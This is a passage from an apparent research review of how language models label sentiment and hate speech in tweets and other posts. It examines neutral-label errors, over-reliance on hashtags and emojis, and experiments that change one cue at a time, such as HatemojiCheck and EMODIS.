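Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For Sentiment140, chance agreement is about 93.2%, so kappa is (0.943 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.16. The shortened SentiStrength had slightly lower agreement but a kappa of 0.52. Readers would have learned far more from the kappa for the two labellings of the 18.6 million tweets than from their similar totals.

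SentiStrength also relied too heavily on individual words when scoring tweets about science. Many of the tweets simply repeated the paper's title, and SentiStrength scored "cancer" at −4 and "disease" at −3, whatever the writer thought of the research. When Friedrich and colleagues deleted the title words, the share of tweets scored neutral rose from 54.0% to 80.6%. Removing 51 words such as "cancer", "obesity" and "baby" from the program's word list raised it further, to 89.2%, although the program then missed two of the six negative tweets. The GPT-4o-mini study lacks this kind of cue test. SentiStrength has little except words to go by, so its errors do not show that a language model would make similar ones, but it would be easy to repeat the title deletion with a language model.

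SentiStrength mislabelled neutral tweets mostly as negative, because papers about illness have grim titles. GPT-4o-mini without definitions gave many more positive labels, but its negative share rose by only one percentage point. If removing the definitions had made the model react to sentiment words in general, the negative share should have risen more, since medical research uses plenty of alarming words. It seems more likely that the model counted good news, or the promotion of a paper, as positive. This argument isn't conclusive, because the tweets come from different samples, a model could overrate cheerful words alone, and a one-point rise in the total can hide larger changes in both directions.

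The human labels do support Yang and colleagues' view that the labels made without definitions were probably worse. If 94.8% of their tweets were also neutral, those labels would be wrong for at least 47% of tweets, and the labels made with definitions for at least 22%. Even with the better prompt, many neutral tweets would then have been labelled positive or negative. But this calculation also depends on how sentiment is defined. Friedrich and colleagues treated it as the writer's opinion of the paper. An angry tweet about air pollution that links to a paper as proof expresses no negative opinion of the paper, but a reader asked about the tweet's tone would call it negative. Yang and colleagues also cite a later count of 487,610 tweets in which 81.7% were neutral, much closer to their own figure.

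### The evidence cited for the explanation

The supplement cites Bauer, Preisig and Volk's *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT* (2024) for the pattern of neutral tweets receiving strongly positive or negative labels. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of tweets from TweetEval, a standard collection of Twitter tests. The models had to decide whether a tweet was hateful, whether it was offensive, and which of four emotions it expressed: anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Each model was tested once with no examples and once with twelve picked at random from the training data. The scores are macro F1.

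| | Emotion | Hate speech | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.747 | 0.426 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5, twelve examples | 0.757 | 0.699 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4, twelve examples | 0.805 | 0.628 | 0.699 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 0.802 | 0.564 | 0.822 |

The examples raised GPT-4's emotion score by 13 points (0.13 macro F1) and lowered its offensiveness score by 7, a drop that Bauer and colleagues attribute to an unlucky choice of examples. These changes support the general claim that a prompt can affect the labels.

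It does not support the more specific claims. None of these three tasks has a neutral class between positive and negative, so none can show a model labelling neutral tweets as positive. An appendix adds a sentiment test, but only for GPT-3.5, and it reports only an overall score, which was the same with and without examples. Bauer and colleagues did not change any cue or compare tweets with and without cues. In one of the errors they print, both models labelled "In need of a change! #restless" as optimism, while the reference label was sadness. If the reference label is right, this error suggests the opposite problem, that the models gave the hashtag too little weight.

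The hate-speech result is more useful here because it involves a missing definition. Only hatred of women and immigrants counted as hate speech in the dataset, but the basic prompt did not mention this restriction. Only 45% of the tweets that GPT-3.5 called hateful had that label in the dataset. When Bauer and colleagues added the restriction to the prompt, without any examples, macro F1 rose from 0.426 to 0.720, slightly more than it did with the twelve examples. GPT-3.5 had been applying the label too widely, much as GPT-4o-mini applied "positive" too widely to tweets about science, and defining the category more clearly removed much of the error. The cited study therefore supports the undefined-category explanation better than the one about cues.

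### How much a definition can change

Any change to a prompt may change some labels, even if it has nothing to do with definitions. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label 2,210 film-review texts on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. When they also asked it to explain its answers, the neutral share rose from 19.7% to 54.4%, a larger change than the one in the tweets, even though they altered no cue and added no definition. People had labelled 17.6% of the texts neutral, and the model's accuracy fell from 46.1% to 36.2%, so a higher neutral share does not prove that the labelling is better.

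A good test of definitions should separate the effect of their meaning from the effect of their wording. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model labelled the same texts using competing published definitions of a concept, such as protest, terrorism or hate speech, and using paraphrases of a single definition. The share of labels that changed between paraphrases served as a baseline.

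Changing the definition altered more labels than changing the wording for all six concepts and all three models. For protest, a new definition altered 39.5% to 47.1% of labels, while a paraphrase altered 5.6% to 12.0%. The largest result, 61.0% for fake news, deserves little trust because Claude Sonnet 5 gave whole batches of texts the same label. The models also responded to the content of the definitions. For example, all three counted a text about nurses picketing a hospital during a strike as a protest under a 2021 definition. They excluded it under the 2024 edition, which no longer covers strikes, and cited that rule.

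These concepts are not sentiment, and the comparison is between two definitions rather than between a definition and none, but the results still help interpret the tweet labels. At least 24.4% of tweets must have lost their neutral label when the definitions were removed. Outside the faulty fake-news case, paraphrasing a definition changed at most 16.5% of labels on average, so the meaning of the definitions probably mattered more than their wording. This remains a guess for GPT-4o-mini, because nobody measured its baseline and it may be more sensitive to wording than newer models.

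Mamaev and colleagues also found large effects in news material, including full articles, so a definition can change a model's labels even when there is plenty of context. For hate speech, a different definition changed only 2.9% to 5.0% of labels. The models counted at most 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, which left few labels for a new definition to change. Tweets about science may include many posts that announce something good in a fairly flat tone, so the definition could affect more of their labels.

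Definitions do not always help, and other trials of prompts give mixed results. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026), a little added context usually brought most of the improvement, while adding more sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Neutral labels in 2026

Tests from 2026 do not show that language models generally use "neutral" too little, which we would expect if they generally overrated sentiment words. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports a severe case of such underuse in Turkish, where Llama 3.1 8B gave a positive label to 70.1% of the texts that people had labelled neutral. But *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found that models tended to label Bengali social-media posts "neutral" even when the posts contained sentiment words, so if anything the models gave those words too little weight.

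Language does not explain the whole difference, because models also disagree on the same English texts. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested models on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 categories including neutral. GPT-5.4-mini used "neutral" 12.2 points less often than the human annotators and Llama 3.1 8B 14.3 points less often, while Qwen3-8B used it 16.1 points more often. Since the comments and their cues were the same for every model, which comments get labelled neutral seems to depend heavily on the model, and GPT-4o-mini's results in one study cannot be generalized to all language models.

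Human annotators also have trouble deciding whether a sentence is neutral. The two who independently labelled the Nepali sentences in *NEPSEE* (2026) often disagreed about this, but rarely about whether a sentiment was positive or negative. Without any training examples, the best commercial language models matched the best fine-tuned classifiers on this benchmark. However, the benchmark excludes 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about polarity, and *NEPSEE* acknowledges that it does not test the boundary between neutral and positive well. The models' good scores therefore reveal little about how they handle the kind of tweet that GPT-4o-mini moved from neutral to positive.

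## Error rates by length, hashtag and emoji in human-labelled posts

Yang and colleagues had no human labels for their tweets, so they could not count errors. Studies with such labels can test the explanation more directly. If a model misreads tweets because they are short, it should make fewer mistakes on longer posts about the same subject.

### Facebook posts and tweets

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models’ Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts’ Evaluation of Public Sentiments*, compared long Facebook posts with short Twitter posts about heated tobacco products, which heat tobacco instead of burning it. For each platform, they used 200 posts that human coders had labelled as against the products, 200 in favour and 100 neutral. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, two older OpenAI models, received almost the same instructions as the coders, including definitions of the labels and the extra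 options "mixed" and "irrelevant". Each model labelled every post up to 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

| | Facebook | Twitter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all posts | 61.2% | 57.0% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, all posts | 81.7% | 77.0% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, posts against | 86.1% | 79.0% | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, posts in favour | 84.0% | 78.3% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, neutral posts | 68.5% | 70.3% | −1.8 |

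Both models did better on Facebook, but the gap could be chance. A *standard error* indicates how much a score would typically vary from one sample of posts to another. GPT-4 Turbo's two overall scores have standard errors of 0.017 and 0.019, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.017² + 0.019²) ≈ 0.0255

and the gap of 0.047 is about 1.8 times as large. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2. If the formats were equally hard, a gap at least this big would still turn up in roughly one comparison in fifteen. GPT-3.5's gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and it adds little independent evidence because both models labelled the same posts.

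The posts that expressed an opinion account for the whole gap. Their combined difference is 6.4 points, or 2.4 standard errors, but this overstates the evidence because those classes were chosen after the results were known. Neutral posts were no harder when short, which matters because Yang and colleagues were trying to explain errors on neutral tweets. With only 100 neutral posts per platform, however, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

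Most of the errors also don't fit the surface-cue explanation. When Kim and Kim used three answers per post, GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled 28 of the 200 Facebook posts opposing the products, calling 26 of them neutral, which is the reverse of polarity over-assignment. GPT-3.5 mislabelled 49 of the same posts, calling 30 neutral, 13 irrelevant and only 6 favourable. These labels record stance, so a post could oppose the products in cheerful language. A model that simply followed the wording of such posts would have labelled more of them favourable.

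One neutral post fits the explanation. It described a device as using a "patented heat-control technology", and GPT-4 Turbo treated this as praise and labelled the post favourable. But GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled about 30% of the neutral posts, and we can't tell from one example how many of those errors had a similar cause. Kim and Kim also mention that the model labelled a neutral post irrelevant when it used heated tobacco to illustrate an economic principle.

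*Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) adds a second topic, vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), and two more models of the same period. For each topic, it uses 400 opinionated posts and 100 neutral ones from each platform. In the table below, the columns for opinionated posts show the mean accuracy across the two sides of the debate.

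| Topic and model | Opinionated, Facebook | Opinionated, Twitter | Neutral, Facebook | Neutral, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 86% | 49% | 44% |
| Vaccine, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80% | 78% | 66% | 67% |
| Vaccine, Llama 3 | 95% | 92% | 31% | 39% |
| Tobacco, GPT-4 Turbo | 79% | 73% | 71% | 79% |
| Tobacco, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78% | 71% | 69% | 57% |
| Tobacco, Llama 3 | 91% | 83% | 33% | 42% |

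On opinionated posts, all three models did better on Facebook, by about 2 points for posts about the vaccine and 6 to 8 points for posts about tobacco. The models all labelled the same posts, so these six comparisons are closer to two independent ones. The tobacco posts also came from the collection that Kim and Kim had already used, so only the vaccine posts were a new test.

Kim and colleagues give no standard errors because, they argue, simulating more draws from the models' answers would shrink them almost to zero. More draws remove the randomness in the answers but not the chance variation in which posts were sampled. With 400 posts per platform and an accuracy of about 80%, the gap between platforms has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain the vaccine gaps, but probably not the larger tobacco gaps.

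The small vaccine gap also combines two larger gaps in opposite directions. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 92.8% of anti-vaccine posts on Facebook and 82.5% on Twitter, but 83.7% of pro-vaccine posts on Facebook and 90.4% on Twitter. The other two models showed the same reversal. Supporters and opponents writing differently on the two platforms is a more likely explanation than length, which should have made both kinds of post harder to recognise on Twitter.

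The wrong answers on the tobacco posts give the explanation some support. A misleading cheerful or angry word should push a model to the opposite side, whereas a lack of evidence should push it towards neutral. Llama 3 put about 8 of the 400 opinionated Facebook posts on the opposite side, but 25 of the 400 tweets. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 3 and 9. These numbers are small and don't show whether the extra tweets contained a misleading cue. Wrong neutral labels were also more common on the tweets than on the Facebook posts, rising from 18 to 39 for Llama 3 and from 76 to 89 for GPT-4 Turbo.

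Llama 3 had the opposite weakness from GPT-4 Turbo. It was the best model on opinionated posts and the worst on neutral ones, missing between 58% and 69% of them. If it mostly labelled those neutral posts "for" or "against", it was over-assigning polarity on a large scale. Brevity can't be the reason, because Llama 3 missed more neutral posts on Facebook than on Twitter.

This difference between the models matters when labelling real collections. If only 20% of the tobacco tweets were neutral, Llama 3 would get about 75% right and GPT-4 Turbo about 74%. If 80% were neutral, which is closer to the share human readers found in tweets about research, Llama 3 would fall to 50% and GPT-4 Turbo would rise to 78%. A test on mostly opinionated posts would therefore have made Llama 3 look like the better choice.

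Both studies compare platforms, and neither relates errors to the length of individual posts. Facebook and Twitter differ in much more than length, including who uses them and what those users post, and Facebook posts can also be short.

### Tweets and news articles

A better test of the contrast that Yang and colleagues drew would give a model the same task on tweets and news articles about one subject. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) provides suitable material on content moderation, the screening of what users post, with 2,382 tweets and 1,606 newspaper articles from January 2020 to April 2021. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023) enlarged both sets and also tested GPT-4 and several open models. The models had to decide whether each tweet or article was about content moderation and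 whether it presented moderation as a problem, a solution or neither.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared models and settings to help researchers choose among them, but did not compare accuracy on tweets with accuracy on news articles. They did check whether adding examples to the prompt helped more with tweets or with articles, and found no clear pattern. A model's settings could affect any comparison between the two types of text. HuggingChat, an open chatbot of the time, judged the relevance of news articles with 56.6% accuracy at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and with 72.3% accuracy at a lower temperature. That difference is larger than any gap between Facebook and Twitter in the table above.

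Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the relevance task with current models, but only on the tweets. GPT-6 Luna agreed with the trained coders on 91.1% of the 2021 tweets and 84.2% of a second sample from January 2023. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 88.2% and 79.6%. GPT-6 Luna's scores on the two samples differ by 6.9 points, more than GPT-4 Turbo's overall gap between platforms in Kim and Kim's study. The later sample was also harder for the coders, who agreed with each other on 85.6% of its tweets, compared with 93.9% of the earlier ones. Denney and DiGiuseppe scored the models only where the coders agreed. Because two samples of tweets can differ this much, a five-point gap between Facebook and Twitter is weak evidence about the effect of length.

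*Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2024) also combines social-media posts and news in one dataset, with tweets, Facebook comments, YouTube comments and BBC headlines in Amharic, Afan Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The evaluation left out neutral texts, which removed nearly all the news because almost none of the headlines expressed any of the six emotions studied. Headlines are also no longer than tweets, so they would have been a poor test of context.

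Language models may rely on a few conspicuous words in full articles as well as in tweets. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that GPT-4o judged the political leaning of complete news articles with an accuracy of 57%, 59% or 68%, depending on the prompt. The paper suggests that the model "might focus on keywords" instead of analysing the whole article, but does not test this by changing any keywords.

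### Length within one kind of text

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 15,160 tweets about 19 earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires, so differences between platforms don't affect the comparison. Paid crowd workers labelled the tweets by what they were about, such as a warning, an urgent request, damage to buildings or an expression of sympathy. Other readers might dispute some of these labels. GPT-4o did best without examples, with 80.1% of its labels correct.

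To see which tweets caused trouble, they used *logistic regression*. For each tweet they recorded whether the model's label was right, along with the number of characters, hashtags, emojis, typing errors and so on. The method then finds the coefficients that best fit the formula

log(odds of a correct label) = a + b₁ × characters + b₂ × hashtags + b₃ × heart emojis + …

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change when a tweet has one more of that feature and everything else in the formula stays the same. For GPT-4o the results convert as follows:

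| Added to the tweet | Coefficient | Change in odds of a correct label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hashtag | 0.0335 | +3% | 0% to +7% |
| One heart emoji | 0.2166 | +24% | −10% to +71% |
| One face emoji | 0.0996 | +10% | −33% to +82% |
| 100 characters | −0.17 | −16% | −26% to −10% |

Longer tweets were harder to label correctly, the opposite of what the surface-cue explanation predicts. The effect was larger for Mistral 7B, a small open model, whose odds of a correct label fell by about 31% for every additional 100 characters. Because all tweets are short, this result covers only a narrow range of lengths. Longer tweets could also be harder for reasons other than length, such as covering two categories at once.

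Studies of other kinds of text disagree about whether length affects error rates. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested four small models on short descriptions of violent events in Nigeria and found almost no correlation between length and error. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that errors neither rise nor fall steadily with length. It was −0.055 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.005 for each of the other three models. The longest descriptions had noticeably lower error rates, but there were only 17 of them.

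In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models read accounts of rituals and decided which of a list of features each ritual had. The models made more mistakes on longer excerpts. When a feature was absent, the odds that a model correctly marked it absent fell by 42% for each increase of one standard deviation in length (on a logarithmic scale). The suggested reason is that longer texts offer more chances for a spurious match. Several cues of the same kind could mislead a model in a long article in the same way.

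Errors may also vary with length because some texts are hard for everyone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most with people, and with each other, on texts that divided the human coders. A researcher who finds more errors on longer or shorter posts should therefore run the same regression on the errors of a human reader who did not supply the reference labels.

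### Hashtags and hearts in disaster tweets

Imran and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that GPT-4o has an 80.4% chance of correctly labelling a 140-character tweet with none of the other features. Adding a hashtag raises that to 80.9%, and adding a heart emoji instead raises it to 83.6%. If hashtags usually misled the model, adding one should have lowered its chance of being correct.

Imran and colleagues describe the hashtag effect for GPT-4o as not statistically significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If hashtags made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear in about 3% of samples. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because even a real improvement of half a percentage point would be tiny.

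The emoji estimates are too imprecise to be very useful. Face emojis are the most likely to mislead a model about tone, but their interval runs from a large fall in the odds to a large rise. The heart coefficient looks large but isn't significant either. It could also be due entirely to the kind of tweets that contain hearts, which are especially common in tweets of sympathy and support, one of the categories GPT-4o handled best.

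Suppose that GPT-4o correctly labels 90% of sympathy tweets and 78% of all others, whether or not they contain a heart. Suppose also that half of the tweets with hearts express sympathy, compared with a tenth of those without:

accuracy with hearts = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 78% = 84.0%

accuracy without hearts = 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 78% = 79.2%

The odds of a correct label are then 38% higher for tweets with hearts, even though the hearts did not change any labels. Adding the tweet's true category to the regression would help separate the two effects. The other features have the same problem. For example, numbers are common in reports of deaths and injuries, and mentions of other accounts are common in requests for help.

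The position of hashtags seemed to matter more than their number. Imran and colleagues compared tweets with hashtags only at the beginning, tweets with hashtags in the middle, and tweets with hashtags only at the end. Hashtags in the middle often led to more errors, particularly with the OpenAI models, while hashtags at the end made little difference. Imran and colleagues suggest that a hashtag in mid-sentence disrupts the sentence. In "Stuck in #Leeds again after the storm", the hashtag is part of the sentence, whereas the "#blessed" in the tram complaint is a comment added after it. The surface-cue explanation is mainly about hashtags added as comments, which did not noticeably increase errors here. But this was a test of topics, and a hashtag such as #blessed is much more likely to mislead a model about tone than about topic.

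The study's clearest sign of over-reliance involves ordinary words. Mistral 7B often labelled warnings as reports of damage to buildings or utilities. Imran and colleagues read through these errors and attributed them to phrases such as "severe earthquakes" and "category 5 hurricane". A hurricane of that strength usually causes damage, so the phrase is reasonable evidence, but a tweet telling people to prepare for one is still a warning. To show that the phrase caused the errors, we would also need to know how often Mistral correctly labelled warnings that contained it. GPT-4o similarly labelled 24% of requests for help as rescue or donation efforts. Appeals for donations and reports of donations share much of their vocabulary, and the model often confused the two.

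### Why posts with emojis can look easy

Even if models reliably do better on posts with emojis, they may still rely on emojis too much. Suppose that an emoji agrees with the intended tone in 90% of the posts that contain one, and that a model gets 95% of those posts right but only 60% of the rest. Its accuracy on all posts with emojis is then 91.5%. If it scores 80% on posts without emojis, the emojis help on average, even though the model does badly on the 10% of emoji posts where the emoji doesn't match the tone.

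Belay and colleagues examined the mistakes of AfroXLMR-76L, a fine-tuned classifier, with the help of experts in each language. One common cause was that the classifier relied on an emotional keyword or emoji instead of the whole context. From this they conclude that texts with emojis are "straightforward" for models. Both remarks can be true, since a classifier that follows the emoji will be right whenever the emoji matches the emotion of the text. However, they do not give error rates for texts with and without emojis, so the size of either effect is unknown.

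Their dataset would also make over-reliance on keywords hard to detect. They found texts by searching large collections for emotional words, using a list of 275 to 293 entries for each language, so a comparison of texts with and without such words would be badly unbalanced. They also report that annotators sometimes relied on the emotional keywords alone. When that happens, the reference label matches the keywords, and a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

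Belay and colleagues noticed a different fault in GPT-4o-mini, the model Yang and colleagues used. It tended to assign several emotions to a text, though most of the texts had only one. This seems related to polarity over-assignment, but the test excluded neutral texts, so it can't show whether the model would also assign emotions to texts that had none.

Emojis can also help by adding information that the words lack. *FinMoji* (2026) trained simple classifiers, which were not language models, to predict the sentiment of posts about financial markets. With 400,000 training posts, accuracy was 75.2% using only the text, 75.7% using only the emojis and 82.4% using both.

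More recent language models generally label short posts well. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), GPT-5 labelled tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as optimistic or pessimistic about the market. On a sample of 2,700, its agreement with the majority of three annotators was 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 between the annotators. This comparison slightly favours GPT-5, because a majority vote is more reliable than any one annotator and therefore easier to agree with. There was also no neutral label, so GPT-5 could not mistake a neutral tweet for an opinion.

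Denney and DiGiuseppe included a neutral label when they tested GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B on 945 tweets about two US Supreme Court decisions. With six examples in the prompt, both models' sentiment scores correlated with the average rating of three experts at more than 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a RoBERTa classifier trained for Twitter sentiment. A correlation over all 945 tweets can be high even if a model regularly misreads the few in which a hashtag or emoji contradicts the words.

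## Experiments that change one cue at a time

Tweets with heart emojis differ from other tweets in many ways besides the hearts, so measuring a heart's effect on a model's label requires adding or removing the heart while leaving the rest of the post unchanged. If the model consistently labels the two versions differently, the heart caused the difference.

### Building a fair pair

After the experimenter adds, removes or reverses one cue, readers check that both versions have the same tone. Preferably, these readers do not know what the experiment is about.

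The readers are necessary because a smiley can change a post's actual tone. "Missed the last tram, walking home" sounds fed up, but with a smiley at the end it sounds fairly cheerful. A model that labels the first version negative and the second neutral has probably understood both. Without the readers, the experimenter would count the change in label as a failure.

Such cases are probably common. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026), a study of emojis on Twitter, distinguishes emojis that stand in for a sentiment word from those that merely decorate the text. It classifies 76.5% of emojis at the start of a tweet and 91.6% of those at the end as stand-ins. Deleting a stand-in also removes the sentiment.

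Deleting a hashtag is just as risky. Mohammad and colleagues studied 555 tweets that had originally contained a stance hashtag, such as #HillNo. People gave the remaining text the same stance as the hashtag only 68.3% of the time. In the other cases, either the hashtag had been a poor guide to the tweet's stance or deleting it had removed that stance.

HatemojiCheck, a test of whether classifiers recognise hate speech containing emojis, shows what a careful check involves. HateCheck had applied CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues that included the invariance test, to hate speech in plain text. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to emojis with 2,126 short English statements and 1,804 edited versions. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,930 texts. The researchers reviewed the 289 texts on which the annotators disagreed or which someone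 had found unrealistic, and replaced 119 of them. They had written simple sentences meant to be unambiguous, so edits to real posts would presumably need even more checking.

Many experimenters now leave both the editing and the checking to language models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which does not deal with social-media posts, Claude Sonnet judges each rewritten text, and Claude Opus tries once to correct any that fail. Five automatic checks follow, including one that rejects a rewrite if its length has changed too much. Using a model as a judge is cheap, but it may rate rewrites too highly. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) had people and a language model rate messages that had been rewritten to reverse their sentiment. The people gave a score of 0.79 for how clearly the sentiment had reversed, and the model gave 0.98.

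A model judge may also overrate smileys in the same way as the model under test. It would then mark the tone as changed whenever the tested model's label changes, and the pairs that would have revealed the fault would not be counted. *Sentiment Lost in Preprocessing* (Pendyala, Goel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using human judgments for both sentences in each pair, one with emojis and one without.

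### Adding an emoji

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of an emoji's effect on a language model. It tested GPT-3.5 on HatemojiCheck, using a prompt that defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group and asked for a yes or no. Each row below covers several sentences built like the example, with different groups and emojis.

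| Example | Emoji added | Correct label | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I find all [group] disgusting" | none | hateful | 88 | 98.9% |
| "I find all [group] disgusting" | positive | hateful | 440 | 63.9% |
| "I find all [group] inspiring" | positive | not hateful | 112 | 95.5% |
| "I find all reptiles disgusting" | positive | not hateful | 65 | 89.2% |
| "My new manager is [group]" | none | not hateful | 60 | 96.7% |
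| "My new manager is [group]" | negative | hateful | 288 | 85.1% |
| "My new manager is a cat-lover" | negative | not hateful | 48 | 100% |

Adding a positive emoji, such as a pair of raised hands, cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on hateful statements by 35 percentage points. Each of the 88 plain sentences had five emoji versions. GPT-3.5 labeled 87 of the plain sentences correctly but got 159 of the 440 emoji versions wrong. At most five of those errors can come from the one plain sentence it misread, so the label changed in 154 to 164 of the 440 plain-emoji pairs, a flip rate of 35% to 37%.

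The annotators agreed that these statements were still hateful, so this is good evidence of over-reliance. The evidence is stronger because GPT-3.5 usually made the opposite mistake of calling harmless text hateful, yet adding a cheerful emoji was often enough to make it label an open insult as not hateful. However, HatemojiCheck doesn't add *negative* emojis to the same statements as a control, so some of the errors could come from the presence of any emoji, whatever its tone. The labels also concern hatefulness, and a model might handle the same emoji differently when asked about sentiment.

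In the last three rows, the same model used emojis well. "My new manager is [group]" is a neutral statement, but adding an angry face makes it a complaint about the group, and GPT-3.5 usually changed its label accordingly. It called none of the sentences about groups such as cat-lovers hateful, so it wasn't simply treating an angry face as a sign of hate. The model combined the emoji with the words in these sentences, although it let the emoji override the words in another kind of sentence.

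A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model may ignore the emoji but rely on another surface cue. Kirk and colleagues tested Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scored 93% on the hateful statements both with and without a positive emoji. But it also labeled 56% of the statements like "I find all [group] inspiring" as hateful, along with 65% of the plain sentences about a new manager. Kirk and colleagues conclude that Perspective did well on the first test because it ignored the emoji. It seems to have reacted to the mention of the group instead.

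*Emojis Decoded* (2024) reports a similar edit on tweets that may be ironic. ChatGPT labelled each tweet with and without its emojis, and the paper prints several tweets whose label changed. Some combine cheerful words with negative emojis, and ChatGPT recognised the clash as irony when the emojis were included. The label ought to change in these cases. The printed tweets were chosen because their labels changed, so they can't show how often removing emojis changes a label.

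Language models also sometimes treat a cheerful emoji as a sign of irony. *Irony in Emojis* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how likely various emojis were to express irony with people's ratings. The ratings were correlated, but GPT-4o's were generally higher. One emoji that GPT-4o associated strongly with irony mostly accompanied positive, playful posts in the dataset the researchers consulted. A model with this bias might still rely too heavily on an emoji, but mistake a sincere post for a sarcastic one instead of the reverse.

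None of these experiments tested a 2026 model. Some current robustness tests insert emojis, but not to study tone. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) scatters them through the words of a prompt to test how well models compressed to save memory cope with noise. Those emojis add nothing to the meaning of the sentence, so a model could learn to ignore them and still misread the smiley in the tram complaint.

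### The same emoji in two contexts

A model that ignored every emoji would have a flip rate of zero. To catch this kind of fault, *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) keeps the emoji and changes its context, using 1,000 short sentences that each contain an ambiguous emoji.

In one of them, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. The model receives this sentence twice, with the same question about what the emoji means but different added context. In the first version, the news was shocking and unexpected, so the bomb stands for a bombshell. In the second, the context is a discussion of military action, so it stands for a weapon. The sentence alone doesn't settle the meaning, so a model that interprets the bomb the same way both times will get at most one answer right.

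Huang and colleagues wrote the material by hand, and three annotators checked that each emoji was ambiguous and that each context made the emoji's meaning clear. The models gave free-form answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each one matched the correct answer. People who judged a sample of the answers agreed with GPT-4 on between 90.5% and 98.5% of them, depending on which model had answered.

EMODIS reports the share of pairs with both answers right and the share of single answers that are right. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer follows from these:

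one right = 2 × (single answers right − pairs with both right)

| | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 58.8% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 52.5% | 38.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 48.0% | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.7% | 43.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 34.7% | 46.8% | 18.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.5% | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 26.5% | 50.2% | 23.3% |
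| LLaMA-13B | 21.3% | 57.0% | 21.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 13.5% | 49.4% | 37.1% |

The middle column shows that people rarely understood an emoji in one context and misunderstood it in the other, while GPT-4 did so on about a third of the pairs. We would expect this pattern from a model that gives an emoji its usual meaning and relies too little on the context. This can't explain all of GPT-4's errors, because about a third of them came from pairs where it misunderstood the emoji in both contexts.

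Huang and colleagues also counted the readings that models chose for three emojis: a red lantern, the theatre masks and an hourglass. The correct answers were literal in 41 cases and figurative in 41. GPT-4 gave 35 literal and 47 figurative readings, a mild preference, whereas LLaMA-7B gave 11 and 71. The small model evidently had a favourite meaning for each emoji. (A further measure, of how often a model's two answers differ, looks unreliable. GPT-4's figure is 40.6%, yet it got both answers right on 58.8% of pairs, and the two right answers always differ.)

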